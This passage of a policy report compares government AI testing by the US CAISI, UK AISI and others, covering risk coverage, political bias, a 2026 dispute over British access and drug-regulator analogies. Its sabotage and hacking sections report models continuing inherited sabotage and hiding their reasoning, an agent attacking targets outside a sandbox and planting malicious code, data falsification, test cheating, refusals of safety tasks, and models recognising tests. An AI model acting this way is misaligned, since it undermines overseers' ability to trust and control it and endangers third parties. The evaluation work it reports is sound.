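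The July guidance does not cover safeguard tests or studies of whether a model helps people cause harm, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other publications. All three kinds of testing are among the main ways institutes look for serious dangers. AISI says the Network plans to work on agents next. Until the methods for these tests are established, a separate run by a second institute is likely to help more with them than with another set of mathematics questions.

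## Do governments test for different risks?

The American and British institutes both worry mainly about hacking and biological weapons, but each has also published tests that the other seems not to have run. UK AISI has measured how well models persuade people and tested whether models would sabotage safety research, while CAISI has measured how far Chinese models repeat their government's views. A second government could therefore find a danger that the first never looked for, though this makes people safer only if someone acts on the finding.

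### What each institute looks for

The US institute became CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety. Its national security tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI also assesses how capable foreign AI systems are, how widely people adopt them, and whether a hostile state could use them to spread its influence or hide a backdoor, a secret way to make a system misbehave.

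CAISI also chairs a taskforce whose subjects include nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. More than ten federal agencies had taken part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

UK AISI has a longer public list of risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, models' ability to work alone, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society. The institute's work on crime includes a method, published in early 2026, for measuring how much models help with fraud, and a programme against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The institute continued to study persuasion and emotional dependence after replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

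The European Union's list is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act. It specifies four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers who sign the code must assess these risks themselves, so the AI Office does not necessarily test for all four.

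Singapore, Japan, South Korea and France have taken part in joint tests covering fraud, data leaks and hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. Those subjects had to suit the whole Network, so they are a poor guide to what each government worries about most.

| Risk | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Singapore, Japan, South Korea, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Published tests | Published tests | Published tests | Not checked |
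| Biological and chemical weapons | Published tests | Published tests | Stated interest | Not checked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Stated interest | Nothing found | Stated interest | Not checked |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Published tests | Published tests | Not checked | Published joint tests |
| Fraud | Nothing found | Published tests | Not checked | Published joint tests |
| Political censorship in foreign models | Published tests | Nothing found | Not checked | Not checked |
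| Persuasion and manipulation | Nothing found | Published tests | Stated interest | Not checked |
| Emotional dependence | Nothing found | Published studies | Not checked | Not checked |
| Loss of control, including sabotage | Nothing found | Published tests | Stated interest | Not checked |

"Published tests" includes tests that a developer described. "Nothing found" means the risk appears in neither the institute's stated priorities nor the tests discussed so far. "Not checked" means the comparison does not cover the institute's work on that risk.

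Secret testing may fill many of these gaps. Some of CAISI's evaluations have involved unreleased models, ExecutiveGov reported, and CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published at least two assessments after that, but both were of Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By November the institute had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported.

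In September, the White House had still not released its framework for hacking tests, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. UK AISI also keeps some results private, including its 2024 findings on biology. Secret tests are especially likely to cover nuclear weapons, because even the questions could reveal something useful to an attacker.

### Persuasion

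In large experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, UK AISI measured people's views on political issues before and after they discussed those issues with AI models. Larger models changed people's views more. Training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than making it larger, and small open models with this training could rival much larger ones. A political campaign or a hostile state might therefore not need the most advanced model to persuade people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

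In separate research, UK AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters. It found that 32% of those who used chatbots, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In the institute's experiments, chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation about as much as internet searches did. UK AISI cautioned that other studies had reached different conclusions.

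The two sets of results are consistent if models can mislead people when someone builds them to, but ordinary chatbots mostly don't. The British work therefore identified a growing ability to mislead people but did not show that it had already harmed voters.

An American institute could have run the persuasion experiments, but it would have had little reason to survey British voters. It would also have had little reason to conduct UK AISI's survey of 2,028 people in Britain about emotional uses of AI, which found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year and 4% did so every day. These surveys are among the clearest examples of a second government learning something that the host state would probably not have looked for, although they describe how people use AI and do not reveal a flaw in a particular model.

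UK AISI's account names no developer or government that acted on the persuasion results. The *Trends Report* also leaves out the names of the models it tested, so readers can't tell which company has the most to fix. The UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was meant to inform decision makers, not to recommend policies.

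### Models that might sabotage safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research. A model that sabotaged this work could make later models less safe without the company noticing. In UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, testers gave three Anthropic models research tasks inside a simulated AI company. None sabotaged the work. Two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused certain safety tasks, sometimes because the work might affect their own training.

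In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), UK AISI expanded the tests to 297 scenarios and four Claude models. It again found no sabotage when models worked on a task from the beginning. It then tested whether each model would stop or continue when given a work record in which it seemed to have already begun sabotaging the task.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
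|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage already discussed in the record, its private reasoning did not match its visible work in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These results are worrying, but the situation was artificial. A model would rarely inherit a half-finished act of sabotage, although it could happen where several models share a task. All four models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so their good behaviour in the first test may not carry over to real work.

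Anthropic gave UK AISI early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so the company could use the findings before release. UK AISI does not report any change that Anthropic made in response. In November, UK AISI had described refusals of safety tasks as a problem, and the two newer models almost never refused them. Anthropic may have acted on that finding, or it may have trained the models differently for its own reasons.

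UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model went outside the challenge and attacked other targets, in some cases by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. For companies that use such agents, the results show that clear limits greatly reduce the risk but do not remove it.

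The British finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI included these results in the document it published with the model. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, and UK AISI warned that Astra might have attacked only because it realised that the targets were simulated.

Organisations outside government can also test for sabotage. Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not find the low rate very reassuring, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

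### Political censorship in Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the best example of the breadth of American testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI asked it questions in four languages and measured how often its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed little sign of censorship in Spanish or Arabic. UK AISI's list of publications includes no comparable test.

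A government considering a Chinese model for schools or public offices would want to know this. But CAISI mostly tested the model on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and also counted downloads to see how widely people had adopted it, so the results measure competition between countries as much as danger.

In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office credited CAISI with a leading role in publicly comparing Chinese and American models. The letter shows that politicians notice this work, but it is not evidence that anyone used the censorship finding to make a decision.

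### From different threats to different action

The argument for involving another government is that governments face different threats, so they test for different things and find different dangers, and someone then acts on what they found. If any of these steps fails, the extra tests do little to make people safer.

Governments face some different threats. Kenya has to worry about fraud through M-Pesa, and the United States has more reason than most countries to track Chinese competition. But they largely share the most serious threats. An engineered virus would cross borders, and an AI agent can attack a British hospital as easily as an American one.

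The institutes' tests do differ, but different threats explain only some of the differences. Britain studies persuasion, for example, though American voters are presumably about as easy to persuade as British ones. Sabotage by a model would be at least as dangerous for the United States, where most of the developers are, as for Britain. The American mandate mentions covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, while UK AISI looks for it in American ones.

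Money, staff and political choices probably explain much of the rest, but an institute's own experience matters too. UK AISI based its supply-chain test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Its own agents had caused one such incident during a hacking test.

The evidence for the third step is fairly good. CAISI has published nothing comparable to the sabotage results for Mythos Preview or the supply-chain results for GPT-6 Astra. Those results are a foreign government's findings about American models, which is what supporters of a second tester hope for. They do not prove that CAISI would have missed the same behaviour if it had looked, and the developers were also looking.

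The weakest step is getting developers to act on test results. The clearest public cases are OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent and to its biological safeguards in 2025, and both followed tests for dangers that the two governments already had in common. Britain's wider tests have so far produced warnings and published results, but no clear case of a company changing a model because of them. Transformer argues in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that American testing also has little influence over real outcomes, so the problem is not limited to foreign testers.

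Persuasion is an especially hard risk to act on. A company can block a particular jailbreak, but it can't easily remove a model's ability to make a convincing argument without making the model worse at ordinary writing. A government that wanted to use the British results would probably need rules on political campaigning or on telling people when they are talking to an AI.

### Confirmation, or one institute with a longer list

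Much of the two institutes' work still overlaps. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, and they also share some less obvious subjects, such as models that cheat on agent tests. CAISI wrote about this cheating in December 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, and AISI published its own study the following July. The study included a case in which a model given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' systems.

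For the most serious dangers, then, a second government's tests mainly provide confirmation, which can still be useful if the methods differ. In one UK AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, a step that an attacker might need. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions compared with those who had only the internet. A multiple-choice biology test would not have measured this effect, even though both tests belong in the same row of the table.

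The United States could also test for more risks, including persuasion and sabotage, without foreign testers. CAISI's taskforce already includes the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. With a larger budget and a broader mandate, CAISI could hire psychologists to run persuasion experiments and build its own simulated AI company. It could also ask UK AISI for its methods, which would cost less than developing new ones.

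But a government can narrow its institute's mandate as well as broaden it. The American institute's emphasis shifted in June 2025 although the threats to the country had not changed, and a later administration could shift it again. A second institute with its own mandate can keep testing for a danger after the first has been told to stop.

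## Can political interests distort one government's tests?

The US government tests models made by companies that it wants to succeed. This gives it reasons to overlook a danger or keep quiet about it, and a foreign government may not share those reasons. There is direct evidence that the White House has interfered with who else may test American models, and some evidence that it publishes selectively. There is almost no evidence that American testers have softened their findings.

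### How a host state's interest could cause a miss

Officials can steer an institute towards some dangers and away from others. CAISI's priorities changed in June 2025 although the threats had not changed, and its choice of subjects follows American interests. For example, it has measured how often Chinese models repeat their government's views, but has published no similar test of whether American models repeat the US government's. However, there is no public case of officials telling CAISI to ignore a serious danger in an American model.

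A government can also run the right tests and withhold the results. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models, yet it went on to publish assessments of two Chinese models. This looks selective, though some secrecy is sensible. CAISI can still tell a developer privately about a flaw, which may then get fixed, but customers, researchers and other governments never learn of it.

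A government has a motive to soften its conclusions about national firms, but there is no evidence that any has done so. In 2024 the American institute reported plainly that jailbreaks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's protections, and in 2025 CAISI showed OpenAI how to hijack ChatGPT Agent. These cases are only weak evidence against softening, because the first came under a different president and the public learned of the second from OpenAI. Softening is also hard to detect unless someone else tests the same model. The American aviation regulator trusted Boeing, a national manufacturer, too much over the 737 MAX, but there is no known equivalent in AI testing.

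The government of the country where AI models are developed can control who else may test them, as the White House did in September 2026 when it delayed British access to new American models.

### Are CAISI's tests of Chinese models fair?

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are the best public check on its fairness, because they compare foreign products with American ones. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

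That is a sales pitch, but the scores may still be accurate. The table shows some of NIST's published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, as percentages of tasks solved. GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss are American, and of these only gpt-oss has public weights.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
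| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI published results in which Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score of any model on SMT 2025 and beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks in the full comparison. It would be unlikely to have published these results if it were distorting its scores to favor American companies. CAISI also described GPT-5 and Opus 4 as older models, so a comparison with the newest American models would probably have made Kimi look worse.

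CAISI's description of Kimi was less favorable than its test results. It called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. CAISI also did not mention in its key findings that Kimi came first on a mathematics test.

In its later assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. This was a useful safeguard against bias, because CAISI could not then drop the benchmarks on which the Chinese model did well. DeepSeek had presented the model as competitive with the best American ones, but according to NIST, it did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a software test. DeepSeek had its own reasons to choose flattering tests, so the disagreement is not a sign of American bias. However, outsiders cannot repeat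 the software test, because its tasks are not public.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than other models of similar ability. The comparison excluded American models with much higher prices per token, so DeepSeek faced tougher competition on price. The result favored a Chinese model on cost, one of the measures on which CAISI had found DeepSeek behind in 2025.

British results offer an outside check on CAISI's. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was available by June, so it was roughly four months behind at most. UK AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, so CAISI was no harsher on the Chinese model than UK AISI was on open models in general.

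The scores therefore look fair, but the choice of models to report on does not. The assessments of named models that CAISI has published since June 2025 appear to cover only Chinese ones, and use American models mainly for comparison. The US government thus publicises the weaknesses of Chinese models itself, but most of what the public knows about CAISI's findings on American models comes from the companies that made them, which can usually decide how much to reveal.

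### What the British name added to the Kimi K3 result

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model was well behind the leading American models at hacking but better than any earlier open model. Lutnick posted that "CAISI's latest report" showed Kimi K3 was behind, and credited America's innovators for the country's lead. He did not mention UK AISI, which had also signed the report.

American officials were making a wider case against Moonshot at the time. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests the hacking results fit this accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about hacking from them. But Moonshot may have put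 less work into hacking than into other skills, and the joint tests cannot show which explanation is right.

UK AISI's signature makes it less likely that CAISI invented or exaggerated the scores. UK AISI has its own staff and tests, and signing a false result would damage its reputation. Unlike Lutnick's post, the institute also cautioned against complacency about the gap because open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder.

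UK AISI did not endorse American officials' distillation charge or Lutnick's explanation for the American lead. Its signature also does not show that CAISI treats American models the same as others, because the assessment did not examine their safeguards. Britain is a close American ally and shares many of its worries about China, so a sceptic in Beijing would have little reason to find the two institutes more convincing than CAISI alone. A signature from a government with closer ties to China, or with no strong ties to either side, would be better evidence of impartiality.

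### What happened in September 2026

The dispute over British access dates back to at least June, when the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

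On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, responded that UK AISI continued "to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

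British access had not stopped altogether. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. It cited a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The US official said the government made the request "because they're American companies" and had the same policy for every new frontier model.

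A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply. Henry de Zoete, then director of UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The evidence that the companies kept models from the British is strongest for Mythos 5.1. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) also links the request to the three models launched on 22 September and calls this Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But the companies did not confirm this, so it is less certain that they withheld those three.

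It is also unclear when the White House made its request. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, and its announcement mentioned the US government but no request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that an order caused Anthropic to restrict the model, whereas most other accounts call it a request. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because Anthropic knew after the June restrictions that the government could cut off its foreign customers.

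On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Butcher adds that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment on this report either.

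Access did resume, as shown by UK AISI's later testing of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, from its launch to the reported reversal.

### Was there a good reason for the request?

The White House said it wanted to secure US systems before sharing new models with partners. This is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking, since it might find flaws in government software that officials need time to repair. But this concern is a better reason to limit the number of customers than to exclude a small team of allied testers who had worked with unreleased models for years.

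American officials could also have pointed to a recent British mistake. On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during its tests. The attacks happened in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then normal in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It has since stopped doing this. A host state could reasonably ask for stricter precautions after the incident, but the official quoted by Politico mentioned the companies' nationality and not the incident.

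### Does it matter who tests first?

Testing in sequence does little harm if the developer waits for both institutes before releasing the model. In the earlier example of 100 dangers and two independent testers, the second tester finds 21 that the first missed, and a developer that waits can fix them before anyone uses the model. If the developer instead releases the model after the first test, users face those 21 dangers until the second tester finishes and the developer fixes them. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

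Mythos 5.1 was a less dangerous case because only approved organisations could use it. According to TechSpot, the public received Fable 5.1, a version of the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. UK AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 after its release like any other customer, but the safeguards would have interfered with the institute's capability tests.

The order of testing also affects how useful each tester appears. Suppose the developer fixes the 70 dangers the first tester finds before the second begins. Only 30 remain, and the second tester finds 21 of them. A host state that always went first would therefore seem more than three times as productive as an equally skilled foreign partner. Nobody could use the overlap method to estimate the remaining dangers either, because the second tester could not find the ones already fixed.

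Going second has one advantage, which is that the tester can check whether the developer's repairs work.

The first tester's results can help or mislead the second. A list of known flaws saves the second tester the time it would have spent finding them again. If the extra time cut its miss rate on the remaining 30 dangers from 0.3 to 0.2, it would find 24 of them instead of 21. But the list may also draw the second tester towards the first one's methods and subjects. If this raised the correlation between their misses to 0.5, the second tester would find only 10.5 of them. These figures are illustrative, but the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

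The second institute can avoid most of this problem by searching on its own before reading the other's results. This also makes political interference harder, because a government that wanted to hide a flaw could otherwise prepare a briefing that led its partner to look elsewhere.

### Is Britain any more impartial?

Britain has its own reasons to be lenient with American AI companies. UK AISI depends on their goodwill and could lose access to the next model if it published a harsh report. The British government also wants these companies to invest in the country, and it plans to use advanced AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks. It would be awkward for one part of the government to publish serious doubts about a product that another part was buying.

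Testing is also a business that Britain hopes to expand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems are safe and reliable, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This gives Britain a reason to make its testing look effective, and perhaps to exaggerate some dangers. They argue that UK AISI could act as an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. They have a point about its origins, but the institute still depends on companies from one of those superpowers for its most important work.

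UK AISI's publications are better evidence of its independence. Its August report embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about four weeks later. There is no evidence that it was retaliating, and pressure from Washington is a more likely explanation. In October, Anthropic published its own investigation alongside another British report on the incident, so Anthropic and the institute were still working together.

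The institute's conduct during the dispute is more telling. UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks only four days after Politico's report. An institute willing to hide bad news to keep its access would have had an obvious reason to delay the finding. Narayan was also critical of AI companies after access was restored. The day after the Telegraph's story, the minister was due to give a speech arguing that they must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves.

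These examples show that Britain will publish some unwelcome findings about American models, but not whether it has withheld others. They also concern behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to discuss publicly. A harder test would be whether Britain would publish a flaw that a company wanted to keep secret, or one that would embarrass the US government.

### Can two biased testers check each other?

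Two governments with different political biases can reveal more of a model's dangers than either would alone. Suppose each finds all 100 dangers but hides ten for political reasons. If their reasons are unrelated, only about one danger will be hidden by both, and the public will learn of the other 99. If they hide the same ten, the public will learn no more than it would from one government.

The United States and Britain probably fall in between. Britain earns less from American AI companies than the United States does and has less to lose if one of them has to delay a product, so it is well placed to report a dangerous flaw that an American official might prefer to play down. But it is less likely to reveal something that could damage the alliance or its intelligence agencies, since both governments would want to keep that secret.

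The prospect of a second test may also discourage the first government from softening its findings. CAISI would look foolish if it called a model safe and UK AISI then published a serious flaw. This deterrent works only if the second institute can get the model and publish on its own. The September request therefore mattered beyond the models involved, because it let the government that might need checking decide when the other could begin testing.

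The European Commission would be harder to shut out, because EU law lets it request access to models that companies offer in Europe. But the US government could still stop an American company from offering a model there, as its restrictions on Anthropic's foreign users showed in June.

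## What have second regulators caught in medicine and aviation?

National AI institutes have worked alongside each other for only about three years and have published few results that outsiders can compare. Different governments have reviewed the same medicines and aircraft for much longer, and later events have sometimes shown which regulator was right.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as an over-the-counter sedative. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1960, West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, licensed the drug and in September 1960 applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it.

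The drug company Merrell expected US approval of thalidomide to be a formality because other countries already sold it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA pharmacologist who handled the application, considered the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. She continued to refuse approval even though the company telephoned, wrote and visited, and demanded approval six times, according to The Independent.

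In November 1961 a German newspaper reported that thalidomide was causing deformities in children, and the drug was off the German market within ten days. It had caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies and 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The FDA had refused to approve the drug, but some American women took it because the drug company Merrell had given doctors tablets to try on their patients.

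Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because Merrell had not shown it to be safe. She did not discover the birth defects, but her refusal kept the drug out of American pharmacies for the 14 months it took for the harm to become public in Germany. She could refuse because US law let the FDA keep a drug off the market until the company had provided enough evidence of safety.

The case is weaker evidence for a second regulator than it first appears, because the American review was closer to a first check than a second. West Germany did not then require companies to prove to a regulator that a drug was safe before selling it. Merrell's argument that foreign sales made approval a formality would have been reasonable only if foreign governments had examined the drug properly.

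### How often do American and European drug regulators disagree?

Today the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both examine most important new drugs in detail. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), who worked at the two agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The first decisions matched in 91% of cases, rising to 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a second look.

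Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, describes the nine disagreements in the first round. In eight of them, Europe approved a drug that the FDA initially turned down. In the ninth, the FDA was first to approve ixazomib, a treatment for multiple myeloma. In the end the agencies disagreed on only two drugs, both approved only in Europe: corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, a treatment for muscular dystrophy.

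According to the EMA, the agencies disagreed most often about whether a drug worked. The next most common reason for disagreement was that they had seen different clinical data. Companies tended to apply in the United States first, so the EMA often received data from extra trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA already had during its own first review. Paquet adds that a few disagreements concerned data integrity or manufacturing quality.

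An agreement rate of 98% might suggest that the second review is almost pure duplication. But regulators approve most of the applications they finish reviewing, so two of them would often agree by chance. If each approved 95 applications in 100, and their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on about 90 of them:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The number of refusals the second regulator adds is a more useful measure. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how two agencies that each approve 95 out of 100 applications can agree on 98.

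| | Second agency approves | Second agency refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First agency approves | 94 | 1 |
| First agency refuses | 1 | 4 |

Of 100 applications, the first agency refuses five, and the second refuses one that the first approved. The second review changes the outcome for only that one application, but it raises the number of refusals by a fifth. The review may be well worth doing if that drug is dangerous, but if the drug is good, the second agency has kept it from patients without any benefit.

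The EMA credits its high rate of agreement with the FDA to years of dialogue, including joint working groups on subjects such as cancer and rare diseases. Those discussions may help each agency notice what the other has seen, but they may also lead both to miss the same problems, and either effect would raise the agreement rate.

Some evidence suggests that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not simply copy the FDA's decisions. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster procedures. In 19 of 28 later European approvals, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

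### The disagreements that mattered

Ataluren shows what can be at stake in the other 2%. Europe approved it in July 2014 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively weakens the muscles. The approval was conditional, so the company, PTC Therapeutics, had to supply more evidence and renew the approval every year. In 2015 PTC announced that the drug had failed a large trial against a placebo, and the FDA turned it down in 2017, according to MedCity News' *PTC Therapeutics Ends Bid to Seek FDA Approval for Rare Muscle Disease* (2026).

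European regulators eventually agreed with the FDA. The European Commission declined to renew the drug's approval on 28 March 2025 because nobody had confirmed that it worked, according to EMA's *Translarna* page. PTC still maintains that ataluren is effective, but it withdrew its last American application in February 2026 after the FDA said the data were unlikely to be enough for approval.

The FDA's doubts now look justified, but European patients could still get the drug for more than seven years after the FDA refused to approve it. European regulators knew the evidence was weak but decided that patients with few other treatments should not have to wait for better data. A second regulator's warning may have no effect abroad if the first regulator has already considered the same facts and is willing to accept more risk.

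American regulators have sometimes been more permissive than their foreign counterparts. The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021. Its maker, Biogen, withdrew its European application in April 2022 and its Canadian one soon afterwards, after Health Canada concluded that the data did not support a clinical benefit. Lexchin (2023), in *New drug submissions in Canada*, judged that the Canadian and American regulators had seen similar evidence. A congressional inquiry criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

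Lexchin looked at all 272 new drugs that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and December 2022. Fifteen failed to win approval at the first attempt, and the FDA approved seven of them. One was lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug. Its maker could not answer Health Canada's questions about the data and stopped seeking Canadian approval 32 months before the drug lost its US approval over a possible cancer risk. This left Canadians better protected, though Health Canada may have been worried about something other than cancer. Lexchin also counts panobinostat, a cancer drug, as one that Canada avoided and the US withdrew for safety reasons. That case is less convincing, because the company gave up its US approval when it could not complete the follow-up trials the FDA had required.

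Regulators may disagree about safety more often when drugs work in new ways. Lexchin cites earlier research on 37 such drugs that had first won approval in Europe or Canada. The FDA initially rejected 12 of them for safety reasons, a much higher rate of disagreement than Kashoki and colleagues found for new drugs in general. This suggests that a second review is more valuable when regulators have little experience with the kind of product they are reviewing.

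Lists of approved drugs are a poor guide to how often regulators disagree. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 185 new drugs that only the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 and 42 that only the EMA did. Most of these differences probably have nothing to do with safety. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, traced 814 US approvals of treatments for rare diseases and found that 271 had no European counterpart by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only nine of the 271. In about three-quarters of them, the company had apparently never applied, perhaps because it expected to earn too little in Europe.

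### Sharing factory inspections

Drug regulators also inspect factories to check that each batch is clean and contains what the label says. American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same plants. Under an agreement that took effect on 1 November 2017, each side can rely on the other's inspection reports instead.

The US and EU first had to establish that they could trust each other's inspectors. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes the American side. From 2014, FDA experts watched EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states and judged whether each could inspect to an American standard. The FDA also needed assurance that each inspectorate had adequate rules against conflicts of interest, and a confidentiality agreement with each one, because inspection reports contain trade secrets. It finished this work for the most common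 type of inspection in July 2019. The EU assessed the FDA in the same way and confirmed its capability in June 2017, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

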